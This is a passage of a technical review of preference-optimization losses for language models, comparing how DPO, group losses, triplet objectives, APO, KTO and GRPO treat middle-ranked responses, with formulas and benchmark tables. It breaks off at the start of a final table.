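In a second experiment, the models generated their own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Ranking four responses instead of two helped only with the robust loss. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses beat those of the starting model in 67.2% of cases with lists of two and 65.6% with lists of four. With the robust loss at ρ = 0.05, the figures were 69.5% and 71.9%.

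### The same rankings, whole or split

A direct test of Plackett-Luce against rank-breaking should use the same rankings for both. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports such a test in robot learning. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images in each of four sets by how close the task was to completion. A reward model then learned from these rankings, either whole or split into pairs. Both versions used the same number of queries. The table shows average success rates in percent over five runs.

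| Images per ranking | Drawer, whole | Drawer, split | Door, whole | Door, split | Button, whole | Button, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 40 | 44 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 | 86 | 84 | 48 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| 5 | 81 | 89 | 54 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

Rankings split into pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons, and whole rankings did better in three. The only difference that was significant before correction was on the button task with five images, and its p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons. Asking for a single pair per query, with the same number of comparison sets, gave success rates of 89%, 39% and 38%, so the longer rankings also had no clear advantage over plain pairs.

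With standard errors of up to 22 points, the experiment could only have detected a very large difference. For equally good items, the theoretical saving from using whole rankings of three to five items is 4 to 8%, which is too small for five runs to detect. Katkuri and colleagues also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that rank-breaking was faster and performed better than Plackett-Luce on the same rankings. A developer who already has full rankings can therefore start with all the pairs, averaged within each prompt. This keeps each middle response's wins and losses, and needs no assumption about how annotators build a ranking.

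## Good and bad groups, and the practice of dropping the middle

Many developers score several responses to a prompt but don't keep their order. They put the better responses in a good set and the worse ones in a bad set, and train the model to prefer the good set to the bad one. This group objective uses more responses than a single pair does, but it has no place for a middle response, so the developer has to put it in one of the two sets or leave it out.

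### Four group losses

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four group losses. In the formulas below, s is a response's implicit reward, g is a good response and b is a bad one.

- The mean margin compares the average rewards of the two sets: −log σ(mean of s_g − mean of s_b).
- The all-pairs loss applies the DPO loss to every good-bad pair and averages the results: the mean of −log σ(s_g − s_b).
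- The softmax loss compares each good response with all the bad ones together: the mean over g of −log σ(s_g − log Σ exp(s_b)).
- MPO, or multi-preference optimization, compares the sets as wholes: −log [Σ exp(s_g) / (Σ exp(s_g) + Σ exp(s_b))].

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, derive the last loss by imagining someone picks one response from the whole pool with probability proportional to exp(s). The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the pick comes from the good set. If each set has only one response, all four losses reduce to DPO.

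The table shows the gradients for A, B and C, in that order, when all three start with equal rewards. A negative gradient means training raises the reward.

| Loss | A and B good, C bad | A good, B and C bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | −1/4, −1/4, +1/2 | −1/2, +1/4, +1/4 |
| All pairs | −1/4, −1/4, +1/2 | −1/2, +1/4, +1/4 |
| Softmax | −1/4, −1/4, +1/2 | −2/3, +1/3, +1/3 |
| MPO | −1/6, −1/6, +1/3 | −2/3, +1/3, +1/3 |

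B's gradient depends entirely on whether the developer puts it in the good set or the bad set. Under MPO the gradient is −1/6 in the good set and +1/3 in the bad set, so training pushes the same response up in the first case and down twice as fast in the second. In both cases, B gets the same gradient as the other member of its set.

The losses start to behave differently once the model has learned something. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C have reached their true values of 2, 1 and 0, and A and B are both in the good set. The mean margin still raises both equally, with a push of 0.09 each. The all-pairs loss raises B more than A (0.13 against 0.06), because B has the smaller lead over C. MPO raises A more than B (0.07 against 0.02), because it divides the push in proportion to exp(s). MPO's loss can be low even when only one good response has a high reward. If A's reward were 5, B's −5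 and C's 0, the probability of picking a good response would be over 99%, and the loss would be close to zero although B is far below C.

If B is in the bad set, MPO pushes it down harder than C, because B is the stronger competitor to A. At rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the push is 0.24 on B and 0.09 on C. Gupta and colleagues prove that the MPO loss reaches its minimum as the probabilities of all the bad responses approach zero. They see this as an advantage over InfoNCA, an earlier loss that converts the scores into target shares and would leave B with a share of 24%. Driving the probability toward zero is right for a really bad response, but MPO also does this to a close second that falls just below the line.

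### Softening the line

Gupta and colleagues split responses at the mean score for the prompt, and only responses strictly above the mean count as good. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the middle response, B, is exactly at the mean, so it goes into the bad set. If B had scored 1.1, the mean would have been 1.03 and B would have counted as good.

The weighted version, W-MPO, reduces the influence of responses that score near the mean. It adds a term to each response's exponent, equal to a constant α times the distance between the response's score and the mean. The main text uses the absolute distance, so very good and very bad responses both count for more. The appendix uses the signed distance (called the advantage in reinforcement learning), which is positive above the mean and negative below it. The two versions treat the worst response quite differently. The table shows their gradients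 at equal rewards with α = 1.

| Version | B, just below the line | B, just above the line | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| W-MPO, absolute distance | +0.16 | −0.11 | +0.42 |
| W-MPO, signed distance | +0.24 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

Either version nearly halves the jump in B's gradient at the line, from 0.50 to 0.27. But with the signed distance, training lowers a middle response almost three times as hard as the worst one, the opposite of the stated aim of emphasising outliers.

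Gupta and colleagues tested these losses on UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO, one good response against the rest | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The method in the third row puts every response except the best into the bad set, and it does worse than MPO on both models. This suggests that good runners-up should not be treated as bad. But AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of over a point, and the gap on Llama could be due to chance.

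The same team's next method, *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), gives this idea only weak support. It drops DPO's frozen starting model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Longer texts tend to have higher averages, so a model can lower the score of a bad response by learning to end it early. REFA therefore adds a penalty for stopping too soon. With UltraFeedback's responses, training on one good response against the rest scored 20.4 on Mistral and 25.5 on Llama, compared with 22.8 and 25.6 for two sets split at the mean. When the models generated the responses themselves, the figures were 33.1 and 49.6 against 32.5 and 49.7. Putting the runners-up in the bad set led to a clearly lower score in only one of these four comparisons, Mistral with UltraFeedback's responses.

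The evidence for weighting by score is more consistent. W-REFA, the weighted version, scored 24.6 and 26.6 on UltraFeedback's responses, one or two points above the unweighted version. The REFA paper recommends the unweighted loss for responses that the model has just generated, on the grounds that errors in the reward model matter more there, but it does not test W-REFA in that setting. In the corresponding test of MPO, weighting raised Mistral's score from 28.2 to 29.5 and Llama's from 49.0 to 52.1.

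That last test also produced MPO's most impressive lead over DPO, 49.0 against 40.3 on Llama. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored them. The team kept the top two and the bottom two and discarded the third, so this result is not evidence about how to treat a middle response. The comparison with DPO is also doubtful, because the team copied DPO's score from the paper that introduced SimPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) quotes a DPO score of 48.2 from the same paper for the same starting model, also with five samples per prompt. MPO's lead over that score is less than a point. The two DPO scores most likely differ because the training pairs were chosen with different reward models.

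### Picking a few bad responses from many

A model can easily write dozens of responses to a prompt, but training on all of them takes a lot of computation. AMPO (active multi-preference optimization) trains on the best response and a small selection of bad ones. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of selecting the bad ones from 32 responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to each prompt.

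The simplest takes the lowest-scoring responses, but these may all be bad in the same way. A second method, Coreset, sorts the responses into clusters with similar content and takes the worst from each cluster. The third, Opt-Select, picks the set that minimises

Σ exp(mean score − score of i) × distance from i to the nearest selected response,

where the sum runs over all the responses and the distance measures how much two responses differ in content. The idea is that lowering the probability of one response also lowers the probability of similar ones, so the selected responses should lie close to as many poor responses as possible.

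| Training set | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (SimPO) | 47.6 | 34.6 |
| Best against the lowest-scoring | 50.8 | 35.3 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 |

Spreading the selection over different kinds of response helped, especially on Arena Hard. In principle, both methods can bring middle responses back into training, but only as bad ones. If all the responses in a cluster are decent, Coreset still takes the worst of them and trains the model to avoid it. Opt-Select can do the same. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an average response has a weight of 1 in the sum and even a perfect one has at least 0.37. A good response may therefore end up among the bad ones simply because it differs from all the others.

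### GroupDPO: more responses per prompt

Earlier studies usually tested one group loss at a time. Leng and colleagues tested all four under the same conditions, on models with 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected responses from 16 language models and scored them with a Skywork reward model. They put the highest-scoring responses in a good set and the lowest-scoring ones in a bad set, then discarded the scores. Each set had eight responses for the two smaller models, while the two sets together had eight for the largest.

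Group losses normally need a lot of memory, because the gradient for each response depends on the rewards of all the others. Leng and colleagues avoid this by first computing all the rewards without storing the intermediate results. They use the rewards to calculate how strongly the loss pushes each response, then process the responses one at a time, holding those values fixed. This gives the same gradient as processing the whole group at once.

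The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

| Training | 4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating the good responses | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random good-bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Mean margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
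| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

In Leng and colleagues' experiments, all four group losses beat DPO on a random pair by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the 7B and 32B models, but none does on the 4B model. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that group losses consistently beat training on single pairs. The lead over DPO on the best and worst responses is smaller, at 0.4 to 1.5 points on the 7B model. On the 32B model, the all-pairs loss is 1.2 points ahead, softmax ties, and the mean margin is behind. Even these leads may be slightly too large, because Leng and colleagues report the best-against-worst pair at a single value of β but tried several values for the group losses on the smaller models.

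The group losses were also unstable without an extra term that trains the model to imitate the good responses. All six preference losses in the table, including both versions of DPO, use this term. When Leng and colleagues removed it from the 7B runs, the group losses improved the model at first, but final averages fell to between 2 and 11. DPO on a random pair, also without the term, still finished at 45.6. Without the term, the losses depend only on differences between rewards, so they can keep falling while the good responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the bad ones drops faster.

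A second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the correct ones formed the good set. This division is natural in mathematics because a final answer is either right or wrong. Training with the group losses gave average scores between 46.6 and 47.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 45.7 for DPO.

These comparisons don't test whether grades help. Training ignored the scores once the responses were split into good and bad sets, so a response that barely made it into the good set counted as much as the best one. The single-pair runs used two responses per prompt and the group runs used up to 16, so the gains support using more responses, not grading them. A test of grading would train two models on the same 16 responses per prompt and use the scores for only one of them, for example through W-MPO or a Plackett-Luce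 loss.

The experiment is also weak evidence for dropping the middle, because Leng and colleagues do not report how many answers each of the 16 models gave. If each gave one, the two sets of eight included all 16 answers, so there was no middle to drop. They did discard prompts where the two sets' scores overlapped at the boundary.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Developers who train on single pairs face a similar choice. If they have many scored responses, they must choose two, and they usually keep the best and the worst.

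Xiao and colleagues found that this rule works less well as the number of samples grows. They trained four models, based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on pairs of the models' own responses, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. When they raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, performance mostly stagnated or fell, even though the best of 200 responses is better than the best of 5.

To find out why, they took seven responses from each set of 200: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. The best results usually came from choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on this kind of pair scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about three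 points more than when trained on the best and worst responses. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the AlpacaEval score fell to 34.6%.

A wide gap worked much better than a narrow one, but the widest gap was not the best. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss among the pairs whose loss the team recorded, which suggests that the two responses are too easy to tell apart. The worst of 200 responses may be garbled or off-topic, and learning to avoid it won't help a model that almost never writes such responses.

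Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones, which they treat as approximating two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, however, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule still worked, so the exact position probably doesn't matter much as long as the rejected response is clearly below average and not the very worst. With 400 samples, the rule scored 49.1, compared with 42.0 for pairing the best and worst of the 400. But the published score for pairing the best and worst of five samples is 48.2, so the rule mainly prevents the drop in score that extra samples would otherwise cause.

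### The quality of the chosen response

A wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses often comes with a better chosen response, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They scored responses with a Skywork reward model and labelled five per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO on different combinations of these responses, and averaged three runs for each combination. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

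| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

Some of the clearest evidence on how a middle response works in a pair comes from experiments on UltraFeedback. Using the medium response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, while using it instead of the best as the chosen one lowered it by 9.8 points. Even using the second-best response as the rejected one reduced the win rate little.

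Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If w(y) is how often response y appears as the chosen one and l(y) how often it appears as the rejected one, then

π(y | x) ∝ [w(y)/l(y)]^(1/β) · π₀(y | x).

A response that is chosen as often as it is rejected has a ratio of one, so its probability changes only through the normalizing constant. A response that appears only as rejected has a ratio of zero, however good it is. The rejected responses therefore matter mostly where they overlap with the chosen ones, and making them worse changes little. The formula assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which isn't true when the label comes from comparing the two.

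If DPO's gains come mostly from the chosen response, simply imitating that response should do nearly as well. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, imitating the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, close to the 37.6 from DPO with the same chosen responses and rejected ones from the model itself. Leng and colleagues found a larger gap. On their 7B model, imitation scored 42.7 and DPO on a random pair scored 48.5, so the bad responses clearly contributed something. However, their imitation runs used all the good responses instead of only the best one, and their tests were mostly about mathematics, reasoning and coding, where learning to avoid a typical error may help more than in open-ended chat.

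### The case for close pairs of good responses

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about quality gaps in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*. They argue that a model learns little from a pair in which one response is obviously better, and that the most useful data consists of good responses of similar quality.

The method computes the mean and variance of the response scores for each prompt. The top third of prompts by variance form one group. The method splits the rest, where the responses are close in quality, into groups with high and low averages. In the main experiment, a response's score is its similarity to an answer written by GPT-4o. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after training on each group of UltraFeedback prompts using the dataset's original GPT-4 labels.

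| Training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, SimPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, high average | 6.7 | 5.8 | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Close, low average | 7.2 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| High variance | 6.9 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Random third | 6.8 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| All prompts | 6.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

On Llama, the close pairs of good responses did far better than any other third of the data, and with SimPO they beat the full dataset. On Mistral, all the AlpacaEval scores were within about a point of each other, but the same group did clearly better with SimPO on two other benchmarks.

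The comparison mixes closeness with quality, because Lee and colleagues split only the close prompts by average score. Comparing the low-average close prompts with the high-variance prompts should isolate the effect of closeness, and the results are mixed. On Llama with SimPO, the low-average close group scored 5.2 against 4.2 when similarity to GPT-4o provided the scores, but 4.4 against 5.2 with ArmoRM and 4.4 against 5.0 with GPT-4's ratings. The high-average close group scored much higher with all three, at 25.2, 27.6 and 16.3, so quality seems to explain most of the benefit.

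### Why the studies disagree about gaps

Pan and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Khaki and colleagues and by Gou and Nguyen, as evidence that larger gaps improve DPO. Xiao and colleagues' results mostly support this, up to a point. Lee and colleagues' results seem to contradict it, and the likely explanations are the source of the labels, noise in them, and the model being trained.

The scoring method probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Lee and colleagues got the same ranking of their best group with three different methods, including ArmoRM, the reward model that Xiao and colleagues used. The model being trained matters more, since the choice of group had little effect on Mistral's AlpacaEval results. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3-8B and found that narrow gaps did badly.

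The studies differ mainly in what they changed. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. They held the chosen response fixed and narrowed the gap by using a better rejected response. In their worst example, the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, which under a normal distribution makes it better than 84% of the model's own responses. Training then lowered the probability of text better than the model usually wrote. Lee and colleagues compared whole prompts. When they selected prompts with close responses and a high average, they also removed those with mostly poor responses.

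Pan and colleagues tested both situations. They built four versions of an UltraFeedback dataset, varying the quality of the chosen responses (higher or lower) and the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses (wide or narrow). The table shows the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Chosen response | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 33.0 | 28.4 |
| Lower quality | 24.3 | 21.3 |

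Narrow gaps with good responses led to higher scores than wide gaps with poor ones, 28.4 to 24.3, which matches Lee and colleagues' result. At both quality levels, wide gaps led to higher scores than narrow ones, which matches Xiao and colleagues' result. In the top row, however, the wide-gap pairs also had slightly higher-scoring chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, a wider gap added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues never tested prompts with both a wide gap and a high-quality chosen response, the best combination in this table.

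A developer with reliable scores should therefore look for the best chosen response first, then for a rejected response that is clearly worse but not the worst of a very large sample. This drops most middle responses, which appears to lower the win rate only slightly. The advice could change for human labels, because people often disagree about close pairs, and these experiments hardly address that noise. Lee and colleagues used one dataset with human labels, but training on it barely changed the model, whose AlpacaEval score rose from 4.0 to between 4.2 and 5.0, whichever prompts they selected.

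## Triplet objectives and anchors of absolute quality

Triplet objectives are losses over three items, so they seem like a natural way to include the middle response that pairs and good-bad sets leave out. But the name covers two kinds of loss. A metric triplet loss compares the distances between three items. A three-response loss takes three answers to one prompt, ranked from best to worst, and uses each differently in training.

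### The metric triplet loss

Each training example for the metric loss has an anchor a, a positive example p that resembles it, and a negative example n that doesn't. A model f turns each item into a list of numbers, which works like a position in space. The loss is

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m),

where the double bars stand for distance and m is a margin. Training pulls the anchor towards the positive example and away from the negative one until the two squared distances differ by at least m. With a margin of 1, squared distances of 2 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, while distances of 2 and 4 give none.

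FaceNet, a face-recognition system that Google researchers described in 2015, popularized the triplet loss. The anchor and the positive example were two photographs of the same person, and the negative example showed someone else. This task has no middle case, because a photograph either shows that person or doesn't.

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin et al., 2025) applies the triplet loss from metric learning to preference pairs. Its method, TI-DPO, uses the chosen response as the positive example and the rejected response as the negative one. The anchor is a new response that the model generates during training from a context that begins with the chosen response.

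In TI-DPO, two responses are close if training has changed the probabilities of their tokens in similar ways. To compute the distance, TI-DPO takes the log of each token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. At each position, it subtracts one response's value from the other's and squares the difference, then adds up the squares. Before training, every distance is zero and so is the gradient of the triplet term, so the term has no effect until the rest of the loss has changed the model.

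The rest of the loss is a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. Averaged over three base models and six tests, TI-DPO scored 62.3, ordinary DPO 57.7 and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, 62.1. In an ablation on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised the average over six kinds of task from 54.0 to 60.7. It reached 58.3 without the triplet term and 56.6 with equal weights for all tokens. The triplet term seems to help, but the token weights matter more. These scores have no error bars.

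Yang and colleagues call the anchor an intermediate output. Their example has three replies to a user with a headache, and the intermediate one recommends rest. But no judge rates the anchor, and nothing guarantees that its quality lies between that of the other two responses. If the model writes something better than the chosen response, the loss still pulls the model towards the chosen response.

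### Triple Preference Optimization

The three-response loss in Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, involves no distances. Each prompt comes with a gold response, a preferred response and a rejected response, in that order of quality. The loss of their method, TPO, is

−log σ(β log π(preferred | x) − β log π(rejected | x)) − α log π(gold | x).

The first term makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, as DPO does, but without the frozen starting model. The second term, weighted by α, trains the model to imitate the gold response.

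If A, B and C fill the three roles, B is the winner of an ordinary pair. The loss never compares B with A, so it would be the same if B were better than A.

Saeidi and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and compared TPO with two-stage DPO, which first imitates the gold responses and then learns from the pairs. With 10,000 prompts, TPO scored 52.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DPO scored 36.7. Most of this gap was probably due to DPO's weak first stage, because DPO reached 49.8 when the team used 20,000 gold responses for that stage and left the pairs unchanged. With the larger first stage, DPO scored 7.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 6.7 for TPO.

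One ablation comes close to testing a middle response. A reward model scored five responses to each prompt. The best was always the gold response and the worst was always the rejected one, while the preferred response was the second, third or fourth best.

| Preferred response | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second of five | 77.2 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 40.4 |
| Third of five | 77.8 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 |
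| Fourth of five | 78.2 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 38.6 |

The exact middle response worked as well as the runner-up. The fourth-best did about three points worse on Arena-Hard and MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, but no worse on mathematics. With 500 prompts, an Arena-Hard score has a sampling error of about two points, so that drop is uncertain.

In another test, the gold and preferred responses had equal scores. Results changed little: GSM8K was 51.5 instead of 52.2, and Arena-Hard was 8.2 instead of 6.7. This is consistent with a loss that ignores the order of those two responses. A further test swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every training example. DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero, while TPO lost some accuracy but kept working because it still imitated the gold responses.

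Neither TI-DPO nor TPO trains a model to recognize that a response is middling, because TI-DPO's anchor is unrated and TPO treats the middle response as a winner. Ranking losses and ordered-logit models do use the middle response's position in the ranking, as does a variant of GRPO that compares responses with the median one.

### When distance tracks wording

A metric loss can teach quality only if distance reflects quality. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested a similar assumption for political opinions. They used text encoders, which map each text to a point in space, and asked whether people agree more with statements that lie closer to their own.

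On ordinary data from online deliberation, they do. To find out why, Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets in which wording and opinion conflict. GPT-4o rewrote each participant's statement twice, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. In one example, a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics was changed to say that it should be illegal because religion has a place there. One encoder gave this reversal a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave only 0.82 to a paraphrase that kept the opinion.

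The table shows how often, in percent, each encoder placed the right statement closer before and after training on synthetic hard triplets about other statements.

| Encoder | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

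Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 6.3% means the encoder almost always followed the wording. Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting similarity into a part that reflects opinion and a part that reflects style and vocabulary. People who agree often use the same words, so the two parts are usually correlated in ordinary data, which hides the weakness.

The encoders do contain the relevant information. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn which directions in its embedding space matter for each topic. Distances along those directions gave the right answer on 81.1% of the hard triplets, although this training included no hard triplets.

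These results concern opinions, not the quality of responses, and TI-DPO measures distance by changes in probability, not with a text encoder. But the same danger could plausibly arise with responses. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign share almost every word, while two excellent responses can be far apart, like the warm letter and the list of practical steps. A loss that pulls the model towards one of those excellent responses may push it away from the other.

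### A pair scored 8 and 6

A preference pair doesn't show whether the chosen response is good, even if the distance between the two responses is measured perfectly. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair whose responses score 8 and 6 out of 10, and a model that already writes responses worth 9. The label is correct, but making the chosen response more likely could make the model worse.

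DPO can't take this into account, because its loss is the same whether the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are 1 and −1, 3 and 1, or −1 and −3. The first pair of rewards makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the second makes both more likely. The third makes both less likely, and is the only one that suits a model whose own responses score 9.

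The problem is common. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback. For that model, many "chosen" responses are middle responses, better than the rejected ones but worse than its own.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fix the direction of training by comparing each implicit reward with zero, its value before training. Write r⁺ for the implicit reward of the chosen response and r⁻ for that of the rejected one. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), has two main losses:

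APO-zero: −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻), and

APO-down: σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

Let δ(t) be the derivative of the sigmoid σ(t). It peaks at 0.25 when t is zero and shrinks toward zero on both sides. APO-zero always raises the likelihood of the chosen response, with strength δ(r⁺), and lowers that of the rejected one, with strength δ(r⁻). This suits data that is better than the model's own outputs.

APO-down pushes the chosen response by δ(r⁺ − r⁻) − δ(r⁺) and the rejected one by −δ(r⁺ − r⁻). At the start, the push on the chosen response is zero, so only the rejected one falls. Once a gap opens, δ(r⁺ − r⁻) drops below 0.25 and the chosen response begins to fall too. For any fixed negative r⁻, the loss is lowest when r⁺ is half of r⁻. If r⁻ is −2, for example, the best r⁺ is −1, halfway between the rejected response and the starting point. APO-down therefore treats the chosen response as a middle one, worse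 than the model's own writing but better than the rejected response.

### KTO's moving reference point

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of its own, desirable or undesirable. Training pushes the implicit reward of a desirable response above a reference point and that of an undesirable one below it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also write a version for pairs, with the loss

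−σ(r⁺ − z) − σ(z − r⁻).

The reference point z is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting model. By the definition of that divergence,

z = β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

with the sum running over all possible responses. Each term is a response's implicit reward multiplied by the probability that the current model writes it. So z is the average implicit reward of the model's own responses, and KTO compares each response with what the model typically writes.

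If the model starts with equal probabilities for responses A, B and C and learns their true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β at 1, their implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, and the reference point z is 0.27. The middle response, B, is therefore below the reference point. Labelling B "desirable" would still push its implicit reward up, and labelling it "undesirable" would push it down. KTO does not need paired responses, but it has no label between these two.

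The table compares the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses at the start of training and later, when the chosen response has a reward of 0 and the rejected response has a reward of −2. The later KTO values are based on the assumption that z has risen to 0.5.

| Loss | Chosen, start | Rejected, start | Chosen, later | Rejected, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
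| APO-zero | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| KTO, paired | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.24 | −0.07 |

### Does the anchor help?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, other models, most of them weaker than Llama, wrote the responses, and a judge picked the better one. In the second, Llama wrote both responses. In the third, called CLAIR, the chosen response was Llama's own answer with light revisions by GPT-4-turbo. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

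Each run produced 18 saved versions of the model. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, across those versions on the June 2024 edition of MixEval-Hard.

| Source of the chosen response | DPO | KTO, paired | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other, mostly weaker models | −0.7 | −2.9 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Llama itself | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, revising Llama | −1.7 | +0.8 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
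| GPT-4-turbo, from scratch | −6.9 | −5.2 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the theory well. APO-down did best when the chosen responses were mostly worse than the model's own, and APO-zero did best when a stronger model had improved them. The same methods did best in both rows on the August edition. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of the 18 versions trained with APO-zero on the revisions, picked by its score on the same test. The average gain of 2.9 points is a more cautious estimate.

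An anchor doesn't make up for poor comparisons, though. When GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, its responses were better than Llama's but also differed from them in many irrelevant ways. Training on these pairs made the model worse on average with all four losses. Training it simply to imitate the chosen responses improved it by 0.5 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the responses in a pair should differ mainly in what makes one better.

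APO also leaves a hard judgement to the developer, who must decide whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own and then pick one loss for the whole dataset. Real datasets contain some pairs where the chosen response is better and some where it is worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose a loss for each pair, which would bring back the absolute scores that binarisation removed.

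### The group's mean as an anchor

Reinforcement learning can update this comparison automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

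Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, with a limit on each update. GRPO uses the average reward of the model's own responses as its anchor, and KTO similarly uses their average implicit reward. In a group with an average reward of 9, a response with a reward of 8 gets a negative advantage. The table shows how training affects the middle response B as its reward changes.

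| Rewards of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
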